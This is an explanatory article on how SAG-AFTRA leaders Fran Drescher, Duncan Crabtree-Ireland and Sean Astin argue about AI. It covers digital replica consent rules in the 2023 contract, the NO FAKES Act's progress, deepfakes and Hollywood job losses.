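# SAG-AFTRA's leaders on artificial intelligence: Fran Drescher, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and Sean Astin

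## The union, its three leaders and the AI copies they argue about

SAG-AFTRA is an American labour union that represents about 160,000 film and television actors, background actors, voice and stunt performers, broadcasters and recording artists. The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists merged to form it in 2012. It bargains mainly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. Their TV/Theatrical contract sets minimum pay and working conditions for films, television and streaming, and has included rules on artificial intelligence since the 2023 strike. The union has separate contracts with advertisers, video game companies, record labels and broadcasters.

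The president and the national executive director usually speak for SAG-AFTRA. Members elect the president to a two-year term. The president chairs the national board and represents the union in public, often while still working as an actor. The national executive director is a full-time employee who runs the staff and leads contract talks. Some of the differences in how the three leaders talk about AI probably come from these roles, because a president has to win performers' votes and a chief negotiator has to find wording that the studios will sign.

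Fran Drescher, the star of the 1990s sitcom *The Nanny*, was president of SAG-AFTRA from September 2021 to September 2025. She took up the issue of AI through the 2023 negotiations, and in her speech at the start of that year's strike, she told a worldwide audience about the fear of being replaced by machines.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, a lawyer who joined the Screen Actors Guild's staff in 2000, has been national executive director since June 2021. He led the bargaining over the 2023 AI terms, and in 2024 he testified to the Senate in favour of a federal law on digital copies.

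Sean Astin, who played Sam in the *Lord of the Rings* films, has been president since September 2025. He served on the committee that negotiated the 2023 contract.

### Copies, inventions and forgeries

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. Software can use it to create a performance the person never gave. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that does not copy any one identifiable person. A deepfake is a realistic digital replica made and spread without the person's consent.

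A studio that needs a judge for a courtroom scene can scan an actor and, with his agreement, use software to make his copy deliver lines he never recorded. This copy is called a digital replica. If the studio instead generates a judge who looks and sounds like no one in particular, it has made a synthetic performer. A deepfake is a copy made without the actor's agreement, such as a video in which a stranger uses the actor's face from the film's trailer so that the actor appears to recommend a fraudulent investment. The replica and the deepfake may come from nearly the same software, but the actor agreed only to the replica.

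Copies and inventions are harder to tell apart because image generators learn from pictures of real people. Under the 2023 contract, a synthetic performer must be a wholly new creation, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), a bulletin for members. A character that resembles an actual performer counts as a digital replica. A character with a live actor's voice is not a synthetic performer either, and the contract covers the voice work. Producers must also bargain with a performer to build a character using that performer's name and a main facial feature, such as the eyes or mouth.

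To use a true synthetic performer, the producer must give the union notice and a chance to bargain. This is much weaker than a consent rule because no individual can refuse, and a duty to bargain does not oblige either side to agree.

### What the 2023 contract requires

The contract has stronger rules for copies of real people, which it sorts by how they are made. *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), another SAG-AFTRA bulletin, sets out the categories, all of which cover voices as well as faces.

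| Replica | How it arises | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-based | A producer hires a principal performer and makes the copy in connection with that job, often by scanning | For the scan and for a described use, and again for any new project or different use | For the days the producer estimates the actor would have worked in person; for another project, a sum the two sides bargain |
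| Independently created | The copy does not come from a job on a particular film, and the performer does not otherwise work on the film that uses it; the performer may own the copy and license it | For the described use | The fee that performer and producer agree |
| Background actor | A producer makes the copy in connection with a background job | For the scan and for a described use, and again for another project | Pay for the scanning day; principal rates if the copy takes a principal role; in most cases a further payment for another film |

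The producer must give at least 48 hours' notice before a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the job starts sooner. The request for consent must be clear and conspicuous, for example in a separate rider or in bold or capital letters, and must include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. This is what the union means by informed consent. A studio and an actor may disagree over how much detail makes a description "reasonably" specific.

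The employer legally owns everything it creates from an actor's work on a film, including the replica, but the actor can refuse new uses of the replica. SAG-AFTRA compares this to the older rule on clips, under which a producer has to get an actor's agreement, and pay, before reusing footage. The AMPTP agreement has no terms on how studios must store the replica file. A strike does not cancel consent an actor has already given, so the producer can keep using the replica within the limits of that consent.

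Suppose a studio hires a woman for one day as a spectator in a boxing film and wants to scan her so that it can fill the upper seats with digital copies. Her voucher, the work slip that background actors sign, contains a line permitting use of her "simulated likeness and voice". According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024), such language is void wherever it conflicts with the union contract. The studio still has to ask her clearly and tell her how and in what medium it will use the copy.

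She agrees and receives her pay for the day, but nothing extra for the copies of her in the upper seats. The contract does stop the studio from counting those copies towards the minimum number of human background actors it must hire. In SAG-AFTRA's view, this removes much of the incentive to use replicas, because a studio that has to hire the people anyway gains little from expensive copies of them. That reasoning works for a scene that needs close to the minimum number of actors, but less well for a stadium crowd of thousands, where nearly all the figures are above the minimum.

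Two years later the same studio wants her in the background of a spy film, walking through an airport. It already owns the scan and doesn't technically need anything more from her. But the contract requires the studio to describe the scene to her, get her consent again and, in most cases, pay her again. If she refuses, the studio can't use the scan in the film. In the union's reading, these obligations pass to whoever buys the replica, so if the studio has gone bankrupt and sold its assets, the buyer has to ask her too.

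### Where the contract stops

If a company with no union contract instead copied her face from the finished boxing film and put it in an online advertisement, the consent rules would not apply, because a collective bargaining agreement binds only the union and the companies that sign it. SAG-AFTRA cannot bring a contract grievance against an AI start-up, a foreign advertiser or an anonymous account that has not signed one.

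She would have to rely on the right of publicity, which in some states lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice or likeness. The lawyer Donaldson (2026) writes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the country has no uniform federal framework, only a patchwork of state publicity and privacy laws. Many of these laws cover advertising and merchandise but not a video that humiliates someone without selling anything. Protection after death lasts 70 years in California and 40 in New York, and some states offer none.

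Victims often care more about getting a video taken down than about suing its anonymous uploader, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. The statute makes an exception for intellectual property, though federal appeals courts disagree on whether a state right of publicity qualifies.

### The NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, a bill in Congress, would add a single national right to the existing patchwork of laws. It would give every individual, famous or not, a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, which they could license. Anyone who produced or distributed an unauthorised replica would be liable, as would a platform that hosted one knowing it was unauthorised. The person depicted could have the replica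 removed by sending the platform a notice, without first going to court, a process borrowed from copyright law. Penalties could reach $750,000, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

According to a legislative tracker from the trade group Free Speech Coalition, *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, the bill would also require licences to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years during the person's lifetime. That would put into federal law a standard of consent close to the one the union obtained from the studios in 2023, and extend it to companies that never bargained with the union.

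The proposed right would not cover news reporting, parody, criticism or certain non-commercial activities of libraries, archives and educational institutions. It protects real people from copying, so a synthetic performer who resembles nobody would remain lawful. Donaldson notes that the bill would block future state laws on digital replicas but leave in place those that existed on 2 January 2025, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. States that had not acted by then could no longer pass stronger protections than Congress's.

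Lawmakers have put forward four versions of the NO FAKES Act in about three years: a discussion draft in 2023, bills in 2024 and April 2025, and the revised bill of 20 May 2026. The main change in 2026 concerns free speech. Earlier drafts gave people no formal way to contest a platform's removal of their posts, and open-internet groups objected. The new text adds a counter-notice, which the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes. The poster has to sign it before a notary, declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, explain why the material is lawful, and accept the jurisdiction of the federal courts. A platform that chooses to restore the material must wait at least 14 days, and has to take it down again if the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly files a false counter-notice is liable for $25,000 or the actual damages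 plus fees, whichever is greater. The procedure formally addresses the objection, but someone who made a short parody may well decide that restoring it is not worth finding a notary and risking a federal lawsuit.

The revised bill has unusually broad backing. SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, as did the Motion Picture Association, Disney, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). The union is therefore lobbying alongside studios it struck against in 2023. Their interests overlap here because studios already need consent under the union contract, and they too have an interest in stopping outsiders from copying the stars of their films. An open letter from SAG-AFTRA members calling on Congress to pass the bill drew 16,000 signatures, according to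 *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026).

On 18 June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote, but some senators worried about its effect on legitimate speech and agreed to work with the sponsors before it reached the floor. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 24 June and then stalled. Negotiators tried to add it to a larger package that would also have limited state AI laws and addressed children's online safety, but they reached no agreement.

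On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it, though he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says he feared that the law might apply to satire from sites like The Onion, or to the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, replied that the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and committee votes. The bill excludes parody, so Cruz's worry makes most sense as one about practice, since a platform facing liability may remove a parody first and leave its creator to prove that it is exempt.

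In early December 2026 the NO FAKES Act is still waiting for a full Senate vote. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a changed Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Ending debate on a contested bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so the bill would still need Republican support. Republicans are well represented among its current sponsors.

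## Replacement by machines: Fran Drescher's argument

Fran Drescher announced the actors' strike at a press conference on 13 July 2023, the day after an extended deadline for a new TV/Theatrical contract ran out. Almost 98% of voting members had authorised a strike. The Writers Guild of America had been on strike since May, so actors and writers were striking together for the first time since 1960. Drescher spoke for about five minutes. According to TheWrap's *Fran Drescher Says Rousing SAG Speech Was Unscripted*, she had looked at her prepared remarks, rejected them and improvised.

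### Two sentences about AI

Drescher's speech, printed in full in TVLine's *Watch SAG President Fran Drescher's Fiery, Instantly Iconic Speech*, is roughly 660 words long. Two sentences, which together total fewer than 40 words, concern AI. In the first, Drescher says, "The entire business model has been changed by streaming, digital, A.I." Moments later, she warns that everyone will be "in jeopardy of being replaced by machines and big business", which she says cares more about Wall Street than about ordinary families.

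The rest is mostly about money and respect. Drescher accused the studios of pleading poverty while giving their chief executives hundreds of millions of dollars. She complained that studio bosses praised actors in private and then offered nothing worthwhile in negotiations. She did not name a use of AI she objected to or propose a rule for it.

The transcripts punctuate her warning differently. Entertainment Tonight's *Watch Fran Drescher's Fiery SAG-AFTRA Strike Speech Slamming 'Greedy' AMPTP* has a full stop after "machines" and begins an unfinished sentence with "And big business", so only machines replace people. In TVLine's version, big business replaces them too, which makes sense if she meant that companies would use machines to get rid of workers. Either is possible in improvised speech, but TVLine's version fits the rest of the speech a little better because she criticizes the studios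 throughout.

### How AI became the headline

Fortune ran an Associated Press story from the picket lines under the headline *Fran Drescher says A.I. and streaming mean ‘the jig is up’* (Furman, Fauria and Ambriz, 2023), which put AI ahead of streaming, although Drescher had put AI last in her list. A striking actor in the same story listed AI as a grievance alongside executives' bonuses and residuals, the payments performers receive when a programme is shown again. Another headline, on a technology story reposted in Creative Collaboration's *Fran Drescher* (2023), ended her warning at "replaced by machines". Her sentence also ends there in Entertainment Tonight's transcript, but in TVLine's this is only half of her thought.

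Reporters had other reasons to stress AI. In Fortune's newsletter the next morning, *Fran Drescher's viral speech defending actors' strike blasts Hollywood studios* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2023) described streaming as a central issue and AI as the other sticking point, "with even greater implications". The article based this on union negotiators' claim about studios scanning background actors, made at the same press conference, and not on anything in Drescher's speech. AI was also among the hardest issues to settle in the last days of the strike. The coverage therefore reflected the negotiations more accurately than it reflected what Drescher had said.

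### The argument step by step

Drescher starts by arguing that employers "make Wall Street and greed their priority" and forget the people who do the work. She expanded on this five days later in a television interview with Bennett and Hastings, *Actors union president Fran Drescher discusses ongoing strike and future of Hollywood*. She said chief executives were making $78,000 a day while about nine in ten of her members could not earn the $26,000 they needed for health benefits. When Geoff Bennett raised the studios' reply that streaming platforms were not profitable across the board, she pointed to executive pay again. High executive pay is decent evidence of a company's priorities, but it doesn't show whether a streaming service earns enough to pay its actors more.

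She then argues that technology has changed the business, and nearly all of her evidence concerns streaming. The system for sharing revenue dated from the early 1960s and assumed that a successful show would run for years, as *The Nanny* did, and keep paying everyone who worked on it. A streaming series may last three or four short seasons and leaves "no tail of revenue". Drescher gives no comparable account of how AI has already changed actors' incomes, although in the speech she says that AI, like the other technologies, has already changed the business.

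She concludes from this that the contract is out of date, and compares small adjustments to moving the furniture around on the Titanic. This is the strongest part of her argument, because a formula based on reruns pays less when there are no reruns. The AMPTP disputed this account of its offer, saying that the deal the union had walked away from was worth more than $1 billion over three years and included "first-of-their-kind protections" on AI. Drescher told Bennett not to believe any of it.

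Drescher's broadest claim is that the same thing "is happening across all fields of labor". Her speech gives no examples from other industries. In an Associated Press interview that month, reported in Fauria and Dalton's *Fran Drescher says actors strike she's leading is an 'inflection point'*, she described the strike as a stand against corporate leaders who value shareholders over the people who create their product. So the main thing she thought workers had in common was their employers' priorities. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland gave a more specific parallel that November, when he mentioned a California bill, backed by the Teamsters union, against testing self-driving lorries with nobody in the cab.

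At the end of the speech, Drescher tells the studios that "you cannot exist without us", minutes after warning that machines may replace her members. If the warning is right, the boast will not stay true. The two statements are compatible if her point is about timing. A strike hurts a studio only while the studio needs actors, so a union that expects the machines to improve should bargain before they do. Drescher did not say this explicitly, but she did insist that actors had to stand tall "right now".

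### Power or technology

Drescher's argument contains a claim about power and a claim about technology, which need different evidence. The first is that companies will use any new tool to cut what they pay workers unless something stops them. This could be true even if AI never improved, and what happened with streaming supports it. The second is that AI will do performers' work well enough to put them out of a job, whoever runs the studios.

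Three days after Drescher's speech, Barry Diller, a former chief executive of Paramount Pictures, attacked her claim about technology, saying that AI would not replace actors or writers (Mollman, 2023, *Barry Diller calls A.I. 'overhyped to death'*). Even if he was right about leading actors, a studio could use a crude digital copy instead of hiring someone to stand at the back of a crowd.

Drescher chose that case when she spoke to Bennett. By her account, the studios had offered background actors one day's pay for a scan that the companies could use for ever. "He's been replaced by A.I.," she said of such an actor. But much of the harm here comes from the terms of the deal. If the studio had to get the actor's consent and pay him again for each film, as the 2023 contract requires in most cases, the same scan would save it far less. Her most concrete example of replacement by AI therefore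 mainly supports the claim about power. The technology newsletter Disconnect similarly described the dispute at the time as one about companies using new technology to weaken labour.

### From barricades to "AI being done right"

Drescher spoke more directly about the technology in her later statements. Shortly after the speech, in an interview quoted by Disconnect, she told The Hollywood Reporter that people in all walks of life "are being replaced by robots". She called for "barricades around artificial intelligence, because it's going to put people out of work".

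On 10 November 2023, after the union and the studios had settled, Drescher was more measured. She told Low, in *Transcript*, that the digital age had touched every part of the negotiation, from auditions that actors record at home to the threat of "our very essence and likeness being duplicated". Duplication is a narrower worry than replacement by robots, and much closer to what the contract covers.

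At the union's awards ceremony in February 2024, Drescher warned that AI could deceive people, a danger that doesn't depend on performers losing work. The Washington Examiner's *Fran Drescher warns ‘AI will entrap us in a matrix’* (2024) quotes her as saying that AI would "entrap us in a matrix" in which nobody knows what is real.

Video game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024. They had no contract terms to stop a company from training AI to reproduce their voices or likenesses without consent or fair pay, according to Backstage's *SAG-AFTRA’s Video Game Strike*. The two sides had agreed on many other matters. In SAG-AFTRA's announcement, *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*, Drescher refused to accept "a contract that allows companies to abuse A.I." The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after reaching a tentative deal, and the next month members ratified a contract that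 requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas.

Drescher made her broadest statement as president in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on digital replicas at the union's headquarters. According to SAG-AFTRA's account of the event, she said that AI threatened "workers in all fields, in all industries everywhere" and that society should introduce no technology without "extreme caution".

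Later that year, in Backstage's *Fran Drescher Gives Advice to Aspiring Union Members*, she called AI a "huge threat" and blamed "megacorporations" that expect a certain yield every quarter. She also claimed that SAG-AFTRA was the first American union to make AI a negotiating point. That is doubtful, since the writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when the actors walked out.

In the same interview, Drescher accepted the use of AI under certain terms. By then, temporary agreements covered more than 80 video games and let performers work on them during the strike. The agreements, which Drescher called "AI being done right", set minimum pay for making a digital replica and required informed consent for its continued use. Under these terms, performers can refuse to be copied or be paid for it, but the terms don't cover a company that generates a character from scratch without hiring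 anyone.

### The union and SB 1047

In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA also backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safeguards against disasters such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic, share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, and be able to shut a model down.

The union wrote to Newsom urging him to sign. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024), which first reported the letter, attributes it to the union and names no individual signatory. In the letter, the union outlined the bill's protections against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It said it knew "all too well" what AI could do because its members had already suffered from pornographic deepfakes and the theft of their likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first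 step".

Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland and Sean Astin all signed an open letter supporting SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. It was released on 24 September with more than 125 signatures from the entertainment industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The signatories wrote that the bill was "about protecting everyone". Astin, then a member of the union's national board, also sent Newsom his own letter, arguing that the bill was still needed because no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. The Verge describes SB 1047 as the first AI bill outside the union's own industry that SAG-AFTRA had supported.

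Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

The campaign fits Drescher's view that AI endangers far more people than just performers, but it is weak evidence for her argument about replacement because the bill dealt with disasters, not jobs. Drescher showed her support for the bill by signing the open letter, but it is unclear whether she wrote the letter, because The Verge reports that one of the signatories did without saying which one.

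### Have machines replaced performers?

Work in Hollywood has fallen sharply. A Los Angeles County analysis found that cinema film production fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, according to *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). Entertainment employment in the county was down by more than a third from its peak. In October 2026, thousands of SAG-AFTRA members were struggling to pay their dues or qualify for the union's health plan, according to *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026). The following month, the union was reportedly dropping thousands of members who were at least 18 months behind on their dues (The A.V. Club, *SAG-AFTRA reportedly drops thousands of entertainers*).

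These losses could come from studios making less or filming elsewhere, or from AI. If studios cut spending, there should be fewer productions overall. If they move abroad, filming should fall in Los Angeles and rise somewhere else. If they use digital replicas of the kind Drescher described to Bennett, productions would go ahead with fewer people in them.

The recent figures fit cuts and relocation better than AI. In *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits*, Fuster (2026) attributes the 12% fall in on-location filming in Los Angeles in the second quarter of 2026 to the continued departure of reality television. Television dramas, which employ more people, were holding on. If AI were displacing actors on a large scale, dramas would probably suffer before reality shows, which mostly don't hire actors to play parts.

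MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) reports that filming fell another 4.8% in the third quarter, to 4,171 shoot days, even though California's expanded tax credit was supporting many more productions. Fuster (2026) points out in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that production spending was also falling internationally, so some of the work has disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. The county's comparison with 2019 also spans the pandemic and the 2023 strikes, both of which shut down production for reasons other than replacement by AI.

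These figures give little reason to think that AI caused most of the decline, but they don't rule it out as a cause. Shoot days don't count the performers on set, and the county's employment figure covers the whole entertainment industry. AI could also reduce filming itself. An advertiser that generates a commercial on a computer never applies for a permit, and the statistics don't distinguish that missing shoot from one that a studio cancelled to save money. Producers are also trying synthetic performers. CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* reports that Norwood, an AI-generated "actor", has a film on the way.

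If TVLine punctuated her words correctly, Drescher named big business as well as machines. So far, performers appear to have lost more work to decisions about how much to film, and where, than to AI. A contract has little power over those decisions, as Astin conceded in October 2026 when he told members that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch".

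## Consent and payment: Duncan Crabtree-Ireland's argument

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland spoke at the same press conference as Drescher on 13 July 2023 and made a much more specific accusation. He said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and own the scan. They could then use it in any production "for the rest of eternity", without asking the actor or paying again, according to Gizmodo's *Hollywood’s ‘Groundbreaking’ AI Proposal for Actors Sounds Like a Nightmare*.

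The studios denied it. According to the AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), their "current" proposal let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film the actor was hired for. Any other use required the actor's consent and separate bargaining, with a minimum payment.

### What had the studios offered?

SAG-AFTRA put its accusation in writing on 17 July in *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023). The letter referred to "half a day's labor" instead of a day's pay, although Drescher still said a full day's pay on television the next evening. A long chart of both sides' proposals accompanied the letter. It includes even a $35 offer to background actors who do their own hair or make-up, but its entry on AI omits the scanning offer. In that entry, the union wrote only that the studios had "failed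 to address many vital concerns" and left performers open to replacement by digital replicas.

That Friday the AMPTP published a longer rebuttal, saying it had already agreed to informed consent. By then Crabtree-Ireland had refined his complaint on a call with members, objecting to the "fictional consent" of a background actor whom studios could get to sign away future uses at the time of hiring, according to *AMPTP Says It Agreed to SAG-AFTRA Demand for 'Informed Consent' on AI*.

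If Crabtree-Ireland was right that actors would have to consent when they were hired, both sides may have been describing the same proposal. The studios could say that every new use needed consent, and the union could reply that actors would have to give it before knowing what the uses were. But a signature at hiring is still consent, even if a poor form of it, so his first version of the claim looks overstated. The two sides also flatly disagreed about whether the actor would be paid again.

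None of these statements quotes the proposal, and the word "current" means the studios may have offered something harsher earlier. In another statement during the strike, the AMPTP said it had "explicitly confirmed" to the union that its rule on later uses covered background actors too. The contract that ended the strike requires fresh consent for each new film, which is close to what the studios said they had been offering all along.

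### Why consent has to name the use

Crabtree-Ireland explained his reasoning most clearly in a January 2024 interview with CES (2024), the technology trade show in Las Vegas. He said that an actor on a set gives a kind of automatic consent. If the script contains a line she finds offensive, she knows she is being asked to say it and can refuse. A studio with her replica can make it say the line when she isn't there. She therefore has to be able to refuse beforehand, and that chance means little unless the studio tells her what the replica will do. For the same reason, he rejected consent buried in a "boilerplate sentence".

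The comparison makes the old system look slightly better than it was. Actors have never controlled how an editor cuts their scenes, and an actor in a small role who refuses a line may not be hired again. But an actor who refuses during filming can hold up an expensive production, while a studio can hire someone else if she refuses at the casting stage. Moving consent from the set to the contract therefore gives her less bargaining power, even if the contract describes the use in detail.

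Crabtree-Ireland gave his best example at San Diego Comic-Con in July 2023: an actor hired for one to three days on a Marvel film, her first job as a principal performer. She must be scanned and, to get the part, must agree to the use of her replica in any future Marvel production. He said the studios had proposed this and "never backed off" it, according to TheWrap's *Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Lays Out SAG-AFTRA’s Long-Term AI Fears* (2023). Asked to comment, the AMPTP stood by its rebuttal. In a later strike message, SAG-AFTRA still accused the studios of demanding first-day consent for an "entire cinematic universe".

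Suppose a performer signs an agreement to be scanned, and ten years later the studio builds a leading character from her scan. She agreed without knowing what the character would be, how large the part would be or what her face would be worth by then. Crabtree-Ireland pointed out that the companies themselves don't know what they will do with a scan in five, ten or fifteen years. "So how can you possibly consent to that?" he asked.

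She was also under pressure, because refusing meant losing her big chance. A detailed description of the use would tell her what she was agreeing to, but it wouldn't make it easier to refuse. A rule that covers everyone helps with the pressure. If the franchise clause were optional, studios could favour newcomers who accepted it, and soon nobody could realistically refuse. The 2023 contract requires new consent for each project, so she can't consent to the whole franchise in advance to get ahead of other actors.

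### "It's coercion"

The contract gives less protection to an actor who objects to being copied for the film she is auditioning for. Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board who voted against the deal, feared that studios would refuse to hire people who said no. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent. It's coercion." Crabtree-Ireland had made a very similar argument to members in July, but about replicas for all future films rather than for one.

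Crabtree-Ireland replied at a Brookings Institution event that the union "couldn't have stopped AI no matter how long we would have stayed on strike". He accepted that the protections were imperfect, but said the union had used all its leverage and would not have gained more by striking longer. That is a reasonable defence of the deal as a compromise, but it doesn't answer Sharma's point, because even the best available terms can leave an actor with no real choice.

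His account of the bargaining suggests the studios resisted hard. He told CES that AI was among the union's first proposals on the first day of talks and the last to be finalised, on day 118 of the strike. In his view, the companies feared committing to rules on a technology they didn't fully understand, and limiting themselves in a future contest with companies such as OpenAI and Google. His gains included a right to meet the studios every six months to hear how they were using AI.

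Other members had different objections. The actor Matthew Modine, one of nine board members out of 75 to vote against the contract, wanted negotiators to go back and interpret "the rules of 'consent'" more accurately, according to TheWrap. Jacobin's *In SAG-AFTRA Ratification Vote, AI Is the Biggest Source of Contention* (2023) reports that some members were unhappy that the union had not sought a ban on AI. The actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman wrote that accepting synthetic performers and digital doubles also betrayed film crews: "No human actors = no set and no crew." Drescher called such posts inflammatory, Screen Daily reports. But Bateman had found a gap in the consent argument, because a camera operator loses the same day's work whether or not the actor agreed to be copied.

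When the vote began, members complained that they were being asked to approve a contract built on informed consent after seeing only an 18-page summary. Union negotiators said this was common practice, and Sharma himself explained that the union could not finish drafting the full text without the studios.

### Selling a voice replica

In the CES interview, Crabtree-Ireland also announced an agreement with Replica Studios, a company that makes digital copies of voices for video games. He said the agreement went further than the studio contract because it required transparency and limited how long a company could use a replica. He hoped it would give the large game companies a "roadmap", and warned that performers might otherwise strike within four to eight weeks. The strike began more than six months later.

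During that strike, SAG-AFTRA made another deal, with the start-up Narrativ, for voice replicas in digital advertising. The deal was already controversial, and the union made matters worse by posting a podcast clip of Crabtree-Ireland defending it, according to Culture Slate's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland Makes Snappy Remark Explaining Deal With Narrativ*. The post was later deleted.

Both agreements follow from his argument. If copying a voice is wrong only when the owner hasn't agreed or been paid, the union should help members who want to sell copies get good terms. But one performer's consent affects others. A voice actor who licenses a replica for minor characters in a game may earn more, while the people who would otherwise have recorded those parts lose the work and have no say. Minimum rates reduce the problem by shrinking the savings from using a replica, but they don't give those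 other actors a right to refuse.

### The deepfake of Crabtree-Ireland

In late 2023, while members were voting on the studio contract Crabtree-Ireland had negotiated, someone made a deepfake of him. The video convincingly copied his face and voice to make false statements about the contract and urge members to vote no. He described it to the Senate in April 2024, in *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024). Small print in the caption disclosed the deepfake, but many members missed it, and many contacted him to ask why he opposed his own deal. He never found out who made the video.

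Members approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA. Crabtree-Ireland said he was "very happy" with the result, Fortune (2023) reported. The 2026 contract won more support, with over 90% of voters in favor, but turnout was about half as high, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Crabtree-Ireland later told senators that the video had misled "tens of thousands of people". He gave no source for this figure. Fortune reports that 145,000 members were eligible to vote, which implies about 12,000 votes against the contract. The video therefore can't have persuaded tens of thousands of people to vote no, though that many may have believed for a while that he opposed the deal.

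The case was still useful to him because it was so different from the usual complaint about a stolen performance. The video advertised nothing, so a law limited to commercial uses might not have covered it. Its disclaimer failed, and he had no federal right to have the video removed. When Senator Chris Coons asked why people who don't sell their likeness should have the same protection as actors, Crabtree-Ireland answered that what happened to him "could apply to anyone".

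### What he told the Senate

He first raised the deepfake with senators while the vote was still open. On 29 November 2023 the Senate held the seventh of its AI Insight Forums, on transparency, intellectual property and copyright, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). In his statement for the forum, Crabtree-Ireland wrote that his members' situation was "very different from technology reducing the number of available jobs", because an actor's own digital self could replace the actor. This fear is narrower than Drescher's and easier to write rules for, since the copied person is identifiable and a company can ask for permission.

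Crabtree-Ireland called AI an "existential threat" both at the forum and at a Senate hearing on the NO FAKES Act on 30 April 2024, but he described the threat differently each time. At the forum, he said AI threatened "workers, and humans". His written testimony for the hearing added civil discourse, students' health and welfare, democracy and national security. He was more precise when speaking to the senators in person. According to Prithvi Iyer's transcript, he said unregulated AI threatened his members' ability to require consent, to be paid fairly and to avoid competing against their own digital selves.

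His evidence supports only the spoken version. Nearly all his examples are of impersonation, such as fake songs, fake commercials and a relative's cloned voice demanding a ransom. He was not describing AI that escapes human control, which is what AI safety researchers often mean by an existential threat.

At the forum he also asked for opt-in licensing of training data. He argued that companies should need permission before they use copyrighted works to build AI systems, and should pay a market price. He repeated the principle at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024 and suggested that new laws might be needed if AI companies ignored it, according to SAG-AFTRA (2024).

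An opt-in rule for copyrighted works would protect actors less than Crabtree-Ireland's rules on replicas because, as he acknowledged in his statement, performers don't usually own the copyright in the films and recordings they appear in. A studio or record label would decide whether to opt in, and the performer would get only what the union had bargained for. At the 2024 hearing Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, proposed something closer to personal consent, asking that companies get permission before training AI on anyone's name, likeness or voice.

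By June 2026 Crabtree-Ireland was taking the argument to workers in general. He led a presentation on AI at the convention of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. The headline of SAG-AFTRA's report on it, reposted as *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026), is addressed to anyone whose work could train systems that "may one day replace or undercut you". Consent is harder to apply to this wider group, because a model trained on the work of thousands of accountants doesn't produce a copy of any one of them, and one accountant's refusal will hardly change what it can do.

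### When consent should expire

At the hearing, Crabtree-Ireland proposed a limit, perhaps seven years, on how long a living person could sign away the rights to a digital replica. This proposal dealt with the problem of the newcomer more directly than the union contract does. Without a limit, he said, a 21-year-old artist might be bound for 50 or 60 years, in what he called "digital indentured servitude". He compared the limit to the seven-year rule on employment contracts that the actor Olivia de Havilland fought for under the old studio system. A time limit wouldn't give the artist more freedom to refuse the first contract, but it would let her renegotiate later, when she may have more power.

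Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego who criticised other parts of the bill, agreed with him on this. She suggested an even shorter term, of one to five years, and separate permission for each use.

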